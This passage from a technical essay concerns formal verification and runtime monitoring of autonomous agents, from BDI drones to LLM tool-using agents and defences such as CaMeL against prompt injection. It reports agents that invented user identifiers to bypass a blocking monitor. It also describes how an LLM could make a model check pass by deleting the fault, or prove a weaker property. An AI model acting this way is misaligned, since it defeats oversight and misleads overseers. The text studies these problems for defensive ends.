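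In three research prototypes from another field, the interfaces that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. This suggests that an agent's interfaces are the place to look first, but such a small sample from another field can't show what share of an agent's bugs to expect in each place.

### Whether a proof can cover a machine

Some writers have argued that no proof could close this gap, however much of the system it covered. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished algorithms, which are abstract and open to proof, from programs running on physical machines. For a drone, his argument goes roughly as follows:

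1. A proof establishes only what follows from its premises.
2. The premises of a model check describe a transition system.
3. Only observation can support the claim that the drone behaves like that transition system.
4. Therefore no proof alone establishes how the drone will behave.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) focuses on the relation between a model and the world. In one of its examples, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a missile attack in 1960 when its radar picked up the rising Moon. A program is formally correct if it agrees with its specification. If neither the specification nor the program accounted for the Moon, the program could be formally correct and still raise the alarm.

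The conclusion is hard to dispute, but it applies to every calculation about a physical object, including the strength of a bridge. It doesn't favour testing either, since 3,000 runs on Earth didn't establish what Remote Agent would do in space. The practical questions are whether designers can find the assumptions that connect the model to the machine, and how well they can check them.

A designer can state these assumptions explicitly, as Dennis and colleagues did for the robot that searches for a survivor. The designer can then verify the agent's program and prove that the result follows from the assumptions, but needs observations to support the assumptions themselves.

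Another reply is that people can test the links between the model and the world. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the specifications, the tools and the connecting code, but not for the verified parts. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the bugs they miss is a crash that occurs when a function generated from verified code runs out of stack memory, a resource the proof did not cover. Fetzer's and Smith's objection still applies in cases like this, because people can't state or test an assumption they haven't noticed.

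### Listing the assumptions

A list of assumptions can start with everything the model rules out. For the drone models, it might include these entries:

| Assumption | A flight record that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| An action that starts always finishes, with its listed effects | The drone broke off a take-off halfway |
| The agent perceives the weather correctly before every step | The agent believed the weather was calm while a gauge on the ground measured a storm |
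| Bad weather ends only after the drone has waited | A storm passed while the drone was still activating its parking mode |
| The interpreter follows CAN's rules | The agent dropped a task although one of its branches could still continue |

Numerical limits belong on the list too. Bernard and colleagues had tested Remote Agent's planner assuming that the spacecraft never needed more than 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take over an hour. The planner also had more trouble after the team shortened the main scenario from six days to two, which removed the spare time between activities. A change of mission is therefore a reason to recheck the list, even if the program stays the same.

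If an agent consists of several programs, each of them makes assumptions about the others. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, in *Verification for space robotics*, write these down as contracts. A component with input i and output o has an assumption A(i) and a guarantee G(o), and must satisfy

A(i) → F G(o) for all i and o.

Each component's guarantee should imply the next component's assumption. For example, a rover's agent assumes that every plan it receives includes the destination, and guarantees that it will choose the shortest plan. The designer can check the agent against this contract, but must separately verify that every plan the planner delivers includes the destination.

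Cardoso and colleagues also propose a confidence score. They list four components and three kinds of verification, and find that nine of the twelve combinations apply, which gives 75 per cent. The score measures how many methods the designer can use on the rover. It isn't the probability that the rover works, because a thorough check and a superficial one count the same.

### Testing the model against recorded runs

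Flight logs can reveal behaviour that the model wrongly excludes. A program can search for such behaviour by keeping a list of the model states the drone could be in, beginning with the initial state. For each log entry, it follows all the model's steps that fit the entry, and any internal steps that the log doesn't show. The states it reaches become the new list. If the list is ever empty, the drone or its surroundings have done something impossible in the model.

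Suppose a log shows bad weather, then the start of parking, then calm weather. In the model of the search drone, bad weather can't end before the drone has waited, so the list becomes empty at the last entry. The designer then has to add the missing step to the model and repeat the check, because the earlier successful check didn't cover such runs.

The opposite mismatch, where the model contains runs never observed in flight, is less serious because it can only cause false alarms.

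This comparison requires logs of the agent's beliefs and choices as well as the drone's position, and it covers only what has happened so far. For example, a model in which the processor never switched tasks between A's test and its wait would have matched Remote Agent's 3,000 ground runs and passed the check for deadlocks.

### Monitoring assumptions in operation

Some assumptions remain open until the agent is running. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that designers can't settle assumptions about an environment until they know which environment it will be. The paper recommends monitoring the assumptions after deployment.

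Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, tried this on a cruise-control agent. The agent perceives whether accelerating is safe, whether the car has reached the speed limit, and whether the driver is braking or accelerating. With B for "the car believes", the requirement was

G(B safe → G(F B safe ∨ B braking)).

The requirement is that once the car has believed that accelerating is safe, at every later moment it must either be braking or believe, then or later, that accelerating is safe. The requirement held when the checker allowed every combination of perceptions, and the check took about 20 minutes and 949 states. It took under five minutes and 355 states under the assumptions that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once.

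They also changed the agent so that it could not override the driver. The requirement now failed when the checker allowed every combination, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking. It still held under the assumption that drivers never do this. The researchers broke this assumption in a simulated motorway and caused a crash. Their monitor reported the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

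The tool generates both the environment model and the monitor from one written description. This avoids a weakness that Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues describe in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025). Designers often separate assurance during development from assurance in operation, so their assurance arguments can't adapt when the system changes. In 2018, however, Ferrando and colleagues had not yet shown that the generated model always matches the description. Their longer paper, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), adds a simpler language for writing assumptions and a second case study, a simulated Mars rover. It proposes using the monitor either during testing, to correct the assumptions, or after deployment, with a failsafe.

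The failsafe is essential because an alarm doesn't stop the car. The designer has to know how long the agent stays safe after an assumption fails, and whether a human or a backup system can take over before then. A monitor can detect an unsafe acceleration at once, but it can't check an assumption such as "the weather eventually clears" unless the assumption includes a deadline.

A monitor can also check only the data that reaches it. If the car's sensor wrongly reports that accelerating is safe, the monitor raises no alarm. Sokolsky and colleagues found that software libraries can cause a related problem by changing the format of incoming data before the monitor reads it. They therefore verify separately that every alarm corresponds to a real violation of the assumption.

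Designers don't always have to think of the assumption themselves. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents an algorithm for systems that contain a neural network too complex to verify. The algorithm takes a model of the other components and a safety requirement, and computes the weakest assumption, which is the most permissive condition on the network's outputs that still keeps the system safe. A monitor then checks the actual outputs against this condition. The condition is only as reliable as the model of the other components.

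### Suspending an intention until it is safe

A monitor can also intervene. In a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, Cardoso and colleagues placed one between the agent and the wheels to block commands that exceed a speed limit. However, blocking a command leaves the agent with a plan it can't carry out.

In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025), the agent suspends the intention and resumes it later. The programmer attaches a temporal formula to a plan. The formula describes events, which are additions or removals of beliefs or goals. While the plan runs, a component called a safety shield records these events, including those that other plans or agents cause, and compares the record with the formula.

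If the agent's own next step would break the formula, the agent holds the step back and suspends the intention. For the search drone, a formula could forbid adopting the return goal between the start and the end of harsh weather. The agent would then wait for a storm to end before adopting the goal. Archibald and colleagues achieved much the same by rewriting the plan. The shield would leave the plan's logic unchanged, although the designer would have to express the return as a goal, because these shields don't cover actions. The shield would also work in weather that doesn't follow the model's five rules.

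An outside event can violate the formula before the agent can prevent it. In Ferrando and Cardoso's example, a software assistant is booking a dentist's appointment for 15:00, and the formula forbids the belief "15:00 is blocked" during the booking. The user accepts an invitation to the cinema and tells the assistant that 15:00 is blocked. The assistant suspends the booking and generates a recovery shield, which is a condition for resuming. To build it, the program finds the first event at which the formula fails, and requires the reverse of that event and of every later event in the record. Here, the user has to unblock 15:00. The user does this when the cinema trip falls through, and the assistant completes the booking.

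The recovery condition can't restore the original guarantee. The formula in this example is a safety property, so once the forbidden event is in the record, no later event can make the formula true again. The rules in the paper keep that event in the record after the intention resumes, which suggests that the shield should report a violation again at the next check. Since the prototype finishes the booking, it presumably handles this differently, perhaps by restarting the monitor. The user gets a weaker but still useful guarantee that the booking doesn't proceed while 15:00 is blocked.

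The condition can also be too strict, as Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge. If a drone loses the belief "battery full" after the event that broke the formula but before the agent suspends the intention, the recovery shield would require the battery to be full again, which can't happen in the air. The designer therefore has to decide how long the drone waits and what it does in the meantime.

Shields enforce a requirement while the agent runs, even when events occur that the model left out, which a design-time check can't do. But Ferrando and Cardoso assume that the agent can observe every relevant event, and they omit the proofs for lack of space. Their only case study involves three software agents and no physical machine.

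A shield can prevent a forbidden step, but it can't make the drone recover or finish a task. Adding a shield may also invalidate an earlier verification result. For example, a result showing that the agent always completes and removes its task no longer holds if the designer then adds a shield that can suspend the task forever. The designer has to include the shield in the model and run the check again.

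## Applying the checks to agents built on language models

The drone's designers could work out its possible choices from its plans, but many newer agents have no such plans. Instead, a language model, a neural network that generates text, generates the agent's next action from the request and the results so far. The action is usually a call to a tool, such as a search engine, a database or an email program.

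The designer of an agent built on a language model has no plan library to translate into a graph. Dennis and colleagues listed everything their search robot might perceive, but nobody can do that for an agent whose model takes open text as input. The chance of each action is also unknown, and it changes with the contents of the conversation, including text a stranger put on a web page the agent reads.

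When an agent needs to send an email, the language model writes a request, and an ordinary program decides whether to carry it out. A designer can represent that program's workflow, its list of permitted tools and its record of each task's state as a transition system. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside such a system, so the system has a branch for every choice the model might make. *PerMIT* (2026) gives machine-checked theorems about an agent's memory that hold for any strategy the model follows, even a hostile one.

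*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also models only the tool calls, and assumes that the surrounding program can intercept every call. Interception isn't enough if one permitted tool can do what many others do. For example, if an agent may run shell commands and the graph represents them all as a single action, "run a command", then listing files and deleting them are the same action in the graph. A formula about the separate "delete" tool therefore guarantees nothing about deletion.

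### A task and an arbitrary model

Suppose the surrounding program keeps each task in one of four states and offers the language model these choices:

| State | Permitted choices |
|---|---|
| pending | wait, or start the task (to *active*) |
| active | call a tool (stays *active*), or finish (to *done*) |
| done | wait, or remove the task (to *removed*) |
| removed | none |

The designer wants to know that no task disappears before it is done. In CTL this is

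¬E[¬done U removed],

meaning that no run reaches *removed* without first passing through *done*. It holds because the only step into *removed* starts from *done*. It would hold for a model that misreads every request or follows an attacker's instructions, as long as the program enforces the table.

The designer also wants every task to be removed eventually, which is written AF removed. This check fails, with a counterexample in which the model starts the task and then calls tools forever. A better prompt can't change the result, because the graph doesn't represent the prompt. AG EF removed holds, but it shows only that the program always leaves a way to finish, not that the model will take it.

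The designer can prove AF removed for this program only by assuming something about the language model. A fairness assumption would be enough, for example that a model with endless opportunities to move a task forward eventually takes one. To prove instead that the task is removed with probability one, the designer could assume that the model moves it forward with probability at least 0.1 at every step, whatever the conversation contains. A task needs three such moves, so it would take at most 30 steps on average.

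It isn't enough for the chance to be positive at every step. Suppose the model chooses "finish" with probability 1/4 at its first opportunity, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on, because a long conversation makes it more likely to repeat itself. The probability that it never finishes is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

Half of the tasks would stay active forever. The rule for finite Markov chains doesn't apply, because the state includes the growing conversation. Real models read a limited amount of text, so the number of states is finite, but it is so large that the rule gives no useful bound on the waiting time.

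Changing the program is usually better than assuming something about the model. Suppose the program starts tasks itself, moves any task that is still active after twenty tool calls to a new state called *failed*, and removes tasks that are done or failed. AF removed then holds whatever the model outputs, and every task is removed within 23 steps. The program also needs time limits on tool calls and model replies, or a single step could last forever.

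This guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the work. *Done* means only that the model chose "finish", which it could do before calling any tool. If the task has an automatic test, such as whether code compiles, the program can reject "finish" until the test passes. The designer can then prove that every finished task passed the test. No such test exists for whether an email answers the customer's question, and the graph contains neither the question nor the answer.

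### Plans written before they run

A designer can check more if the model has to write its whole plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In CaMeL, one language model writes a plan in restricted Python based on the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted text and can't call tools.

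CaMeLoT translates the plan into a transition system and checks it against CTL formulas before any tool runs. If a formula fails, CaMeLoT turns the counterexample into written feedback, and the planning model uses it to repair the plan. The plan is an ordinary program by this stage, so it can pass even a requirement that something eventually happens without assumptions about what the planning model will choose later.

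In one example, an agent handles security alerts. It opens a ticket for each incident, and the requirement for tickets is

AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)).

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each of which breaks a different requirement. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks each tool call separately, caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose requirements beyond what separate checks can express, so the result confirms that temporal formulas can catch violations that separate checks miss, but it doesn't show how often real plans need them.

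The formula for human approval is weaker than its description. It requires only that the agent call the approval tool before isolating a computer from the network. In the "safe" plan, the agent requests approval and then isolates the computer without checking the answer. Unless the approval tool stops the plan when a person refuses, the agent would isolate the computer anyway, and the formula would still hold.

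Loops cause the opposite problem, because the translation allows a loop to continue or stop after every round. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this may block some safe plans. If a plan opens a ticket, loops over three attachments and then resolves the ticket, the model includes a run that never leaves the loop, so the ticket is never resolved. The ticket requirement would therefore fail without a fairness assumption. The safe plan in their test has no loops.

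CaMeL and CaMeLoT were also run on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both permit the plan, and it does what the user asked | 42 |
| Both permit the plan, but it doesn't do what the user asked | 22 |
| Both block the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT permits a plan that works | 9 |
| Only CaMeL permits a plan that works | 7 |

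The 22 failures passed because the security formulas didn't refer to the user's request. A stronger planning model would probably produce fewer such failures, as Nikolaou and colleagues expect, but the formulas still wouldn't detect the rest.

They therefore added a way to extract requirements from the request itself. A language model chooses from ten templates, and conventional code turns its choice into CTL, so the model never writes a formula. In their example, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The template for such requests is AG(check → EF update), which means that a password change remains possible after the check. A plan that changes the password only when nothing looks suspicious would also satisfy this formula.

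### Task states in agent protocols

Larger systems divide a request into subtasks and pass them to other agents. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model this for two widely used protocols, one for calling tools and one for communication between agents. They describe a coordinating agent and the states a subtask can be in, such as waiting for another subtask, ready, in progress, completed, failed or cancelled. They define 16 temporal properties for the coordinator and 14 for subtasks. They report no model-checking results and leave deriving models from real code to future work.

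Their first subtask property is that every created subtask eventually ends as completed, cancelled or in permanent error. Working through the description by hand turns up several ways for this and related properties to fail:

- **A dead prerequisite.** Suppose subtask B needs the result of subtask A, and A ends in permanent error. B stays paused until its prerequisites are satisfied, which will never happen. A user or an outside agent may cancel B, but no printed rule guarantees that anyone will.
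- **Endless retries.** A subtask can fail, get another try and fail again. The text mentions retries running out, but the listed states contain no counter, so a model built from them alone would allow retries forever.
- **Cancellation at the wrong moment.** One property requires every subtask that the coordinator is sending out to be in progress eventually, while another makes cancellation permanent. If a user can cancel a subtask while the coordinator is sending it, both can't hold.

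A model checker would return each of these as a short counterexample, and the designer could fix the faults with a few extra rules. The faults would be much harder to notice in a running system, where B would just seem slow.

One coordinator property omits "always", a problem noted earlier. Allegrini and colleagues describe it as "always possible" to reach a reply to the user, but their formula, EF reply, requires this only from the initial state. AG EF reply would match the description. Another property requires every call to an outside agent to receive a response eventually. No designer can guarantee that somebody else's server will respond, but the text allows a timeout to count as a response, and the coordinator can enforce a timeout itself.

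### Learning how the model chooses

Assuming the language model could choose any action gives wide margins, much like leaving a drone's choices open. A designer may want to narrow them by finding out which actions the model takes. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts with a Markov decision process for a small game, describes each state in a prompt, and takes the language model's answer as its action there. Keeping only the states that these actions can lead to gives a Markov chain, for which the model checker Storm computes exact probabilities.

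In one game, the agent has to cross a frozen lake of sixteen squares without falling into a hole, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Eleven squares are neither holes nor the goal, so the tool needs at most eleven answers from the language model. The number is this small because each prompt contains only the current position. If each prompt also listed the agent's last ten moves, there could be up to 11 × 4¹⁰ different prompts, or about 11.5 million.

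Gross and colleagues fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same answer. The verification result is exact for that model, those settings and that wording, but it no longer applies if somebody rewrites the prompt or updates the model. The method also needs a complete description of the environment, which exists for a game but not for an office.

Other methods estimate probabilities from an agent's behaviour in operation. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes a program that sorts an agent's inputs and outputs into events, continually updates a Markov decision process from them, and checks properties as the agent works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProbGuard builds a Markov chain from recorded runs. In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In a study of household agents,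 it cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agents still completed 80 per cent of tasks.

Estimates like these apply to the conditions of the recorded runs. An agent may have leaked no private files in thousands of logged tasks, but if an attacker writes a document whose hidden instructions work nine times in ten, the chance of a leak is 0.9 in every task where the agent reads it. The designer can use estimated probabilities to assess ordinary reliability, but where somebody may be trying to cause a failure, it is safer to treat the model's action as an open choice.

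A designer can also check recorded runs directly. Fang tested several methods on 15 invented scenarios, using an agent with 15 tools that ran on GPT-4-turbo. The best version of AgentVerify, which analyses a run after it ends, scored 13 out of 15 (86.67 per cent). Simple conditions on each separate action scored 12 (80 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant. Although the paper presents its method as model checking, this experiment measures how well the method finds violations in recorded runs, so it does not provide evidence about all runs of the agent.

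The paper's 23 formula templates are also worth reading closely before reuse. One is meant to ensure that a human confirms critical actions, but it requires the confirmation within some number of steps after the action. An agent that deleted a database and then asked for confirmation would satisfy it if the person said yes in time. Another template forbids deceptive replies, using a basic fact called "deceptive_resp". The temporal part of that formula is trivial, and all the difficulty is in deciding whether a reply is deceptive.

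### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and selected 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing requirements for language-model agents. They used GRADE, a system from medicine, to rate the evidence for nine main claims. The evidence was "Moderate" for two claims and "Very Low" for seven. "Very Low" is the lowest rating and means that further research would probably produce a substantially different figure. Most of the seven claims rest on one study in a narrow setting.

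These ratings are, if anything, too high, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "High", whereas the usual GRADE rules start observational studies at "Low". The selection also has gaps. A single reviewer screened the original records, and when the team repeated the search in September, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten older ones that all three screeners would have included. The review is a useful overview of the field, but its statements that no existing system does something apply only to the studies it found.

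In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked the normal route, the agents often invented user identifiers to get around it. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

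A program that blocks every action satisfies every requirement of the form "the agent never does this", but completes no tasks. Enforcing requirements doesn't have to reduce task success, though. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted tool call instead of only rejecting a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the measure of task success rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

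Long tasks are another weak point. The verified systems in the review handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies shows model checking on tasks with hundreds. AgentProof analysed workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it needs the graph in advance, and many agents decide their next step only after they see the result of the last one.

### Requirements translated by a machine

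Because people often write formulas that don't mean what they intended, some may want a language model to write them instead. The review's best-known figures on this come from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests translation from English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The benchmark doesn't test temporal logic, because PDDL describes the starting situation and goal of a planning problem.

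Without special training, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 per cent. If a checker tested only whether GPT-4o's PDDL was valid, about three quarters of the translations it accepted would therefore be wrong.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so these percentages are a poor guide to the error rate a designer would meet today. They do show that correct syntax is poor evidence of correct meaning. Fang's formula generator has the same problem, although it uses no language model and instead matches keywords in a requirement to templates. All its formulas passed the validity checks, but for 23 requirements from the categories the templates cover, the right template was among its top five suggestions only 78 per cent of the time.

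A wrong translation is hard to notice because the check can still pass. Restricting the translator to a few templates, as Nikolaou and colleagues do, prevents malformed formulas and makes the resulting formulas easier to explain to the user. But a well-formed template can still leave out the important part of a request, as the password example shows.

### Models and proofs written by AI

A language model can also write the transition system. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI Agents* (2024) proposes an agent that turns an English description into a formal model and revises that model using feedback from a model checker. Dantas and colleagues describe a later study in which GPT-5 translated plans into transition systems and formulas. GPT-5 scored 96.3 per cent on a combined measure of precision and recall when judging whether plans met their requirements,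 but the study did not verify that the transition systems matched the plans.

Feedback from a model checker can make such a mismatch worse. If a language model revises a description of an existing drone, it can make the formula pass by deleting the fault that caused the violation, even though the drone may still have that fault. A designer can guard against this by generating the description from the drone's code with a conventional program, or by having a person approve every behaviour that a revision removes. In CaMeLoT, the language model instead repairs the plan that will run, so if it deletes a forbidden step, the agent won't take that step, although it may fail at the task.

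Proofs are easier to trust, because a proof checker tests each step regardless of who wrote it. The review reports that DafnyPro, which uses a language model to help prove programs correct in the language Dafny, succeeded on 86 per cent of a benchmark. Failed proofs on the other 14 per cent waste effort but give no false assurance, since the verifier rejects them. As AI systems get better at proving things, more of the remaining risk is that they will prove the wrong property.

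An AI system may prove a weaker statement than the designer wanted. It may also rely on assumptions, because program verifiers generally let an author mark a statement as true without proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) proposes a package of instructions that a general-purpose agent loads before it verifies programs with the Verus tool. Whatever instructions the agent follows, a designer can automatically list the assumptions in the finished proof and ask for a justification of each. A person who understands the task still has to judge whether the theorem is the right one.

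### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Some researchers want to extend guarantees from the program around the language model to the AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model.

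Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can build an adequate world model for the most serious dangers. For example, proving that nothing made by a DNA synthesis machine can harm a person would require a model of what each molecule does in the human body, and biology is nowhere near that. Even with the right laws, the verifier would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. This objection goes further than the point that proofs apply to models and not machines, because it concerns whether people could ever make the model good enough.

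Defenders of the approach reply that a world model can be incomplete. It can leave unknown quantities as ranges and unknown events as open choices, as long as what really happens is among the possibilities. The DNA machine's designers could permit only sequences from an approved list and prove that the machine makes nothing else. They might then not need to predict what a molecule does.

That reply works when a cautious rule can replace the prediction, although the machine then rejects many harmless sequences and biologists still have to justify the list. A comparable rule is harder to find for an agent that writes open text. A designer can prove that no email leaves without approval by modeling only the mail program. To prove that no email misleads its reader, the designer would need a model of how people interpret text. If the model instead allowed every possible reaction, any email would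 mislead someone in at least one run, and only an agent that never writes would pass.

Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for requirements about people, biology and society, and weakest for requirements about what a program permits. The dispute remains open for cases in between, such as a drone in changeable weather, where a world model may be good enough for one requirement and too crude for another. Better AI may help people build such models faster, but only observation can show whether the models allow for what really happens.
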